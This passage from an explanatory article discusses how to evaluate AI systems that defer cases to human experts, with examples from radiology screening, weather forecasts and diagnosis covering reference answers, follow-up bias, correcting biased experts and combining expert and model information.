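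### Better reference answers

One remedy is to have independent specialists review the cases without seeing the expert's answer or the model's. When Bondi and colleagues showed people the model's prediction, agreement with the model rose by eight percentage points on average, and by more when people were unsure. Reviewers who see the model's answer may also become more likely to agree with it, especially on difficult cases.

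When the expert and the model agree on a case, they are either both right or both wrong, so the case adds nothing to the gain. The specialists therefore only need to review the disagreements, which for the clinic means 70 scans instead of 300. To measure queried accuracy itself, the clinic would also need them to review a random sample of the scans on which the radiologists and the model agreed.

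Another remedy is to wait for later outcomes, such as a cancer diagnosis, but the result then depends on how long the evaluator waits. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that measured sensitivity is lower in Sweden because follow-up lasts two years. More missed cancers come to light in two years than in one, so the same radiologists would appear more sensitive with a shorter follow-up.

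Outcomes can also depend on the decision being evaluated, as they do for bail and loans. If radiologists recall a woman, she may have a biopsy within weeks. If they don't, a slow-growing cancer may stay undetected throughout the follow-up, and the decision not to recall her counts as correct. The evaluator should use the same follow-up period for deferred and kept scans, and treat recalled and unrecalled women as having had different tests.

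### Experts who are wrong in a predictable way

An inaccurate expert can still be worth asking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* gives the example of a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are three degrees too high on average, with a random error of one degree around that. Its average squared error is 3² + 1² = 10, which is worse than the system's own if the system averages 4. But subtracting three degrees from each of the expert's forecasts reduces their average squared error to 1. If each query adds a penalty of 2 in the same units, the total is 3, which is still below 4, so asking is worthwhile.

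The paper's method learns such corrections while it decides whom to ask. It chooses both an expert and a correction rule before it receives the expert's answer. The rule can depend on how far that answer is from the system's own prediction, so it can do more than subtract a constant.

The first corrections are poor, so a useful expert may look bad at first. If the system then stops asking that expert, it never collects the answers it needs to improve the correction. The method therefore limits how much of the early loss it attributes to the expert, and favours queries to experts whose corrected error is still uncertain. On four data streams, it had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged.

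An expert who always swaps two categories has low queried accuracy on them, but switching the labels back makes those answers correct. An evaluator can look for such patterns by tabulating the expert's answers against the reference answers. The evaluator should work out the correction on one set of cases and measure the corrected accuracy on another.

The paper also assumes that asking for an answer changes neither the answer nor the outcome. That is reasonable for a weather forecast, but people may answer differently when they know that a model has deferred to them.

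### Combining the expert's input with the model's

In ordinary deferral, the expert's answer replaces the model's, and any information the model had about the case is lost. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this loss can matter with an example in which a patient has one of four conditions, each corresponding to a different combination of two yes-or-no facts. The model has only the first fact, which might come from vital signs, and the expert has only the second, which might come from talking to the patient.

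Each fact narrows the four conditions to two, so the model and the expert each have to guess and are right half the time. Every deferral policy therefore scores 50%. Queried accuracy is also 50% and the average gain is zero, so an evaluator would conclude that the expert adds nothing, even though a system that combined the two facts would always be right.

The result depends on the expert guessing at random. If the expert always guessed that the first fact was "no", a router that could see this fact would defer exactly the patients for whom that guess was correct. The expert would be right on all of them and the model on half of the rest, so overall accuracy would be 75%. Combining the facts would still achieve much higher accuracy.

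Pugnana and colleagues propose training a second model that takes the original input and whatever the expert provides, which could be an answer, a level of confidence, a test result or a written report. The best rule for when to ask the expert is the usual deferral rule, with the second model's expected accuracy in place of the expert's. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the second model copies the expert's answer. In their experiments, this approach did better than ordinary deferral when experts provided richer information than an answer alone.

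Combining an expert's bare answer with the model's prediction can sometimes be more accurate than using either alone. Suppose there are three possible diagnoses, and the model has ruled out one and gives the other two equal probability. The model alone is right in 50% of such cases. The expert is right in 60% and picks each of the wrong diagnoses in 20%. A system could follow the expert except when the expert picks the diagnosis that the model ruled out, and guess between the other two in that case. It would be right 70% of the time. With only two possible diagnoses, if the expert is equally accurate on both and the errors are independent, the system can do no better than follow either the model or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right.

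When a system combines answers, the evaluator should calculate the gain from the accuracy of the combined answers instead of queried accuracy. If the clinic's combined answers were right on 94% of the deferred scans, the gain over the model's 80% would be 14 points, compared with 10 points for the radiologists' answers alone.

Accuracy also depends on whether the expert or the software combines the expert's judgement with the model's prediction. In the Serengeti study, showing people the prediction lowered their accuracy, even though they could have combined it with their own judgement. When they saw only the prediction, their accuracy was 5.1 points higher than with no message if the model was right, but 8.7 points lower if it was wrong. It may be safer to get the expert's answer first and then have the software combine it with the model's.
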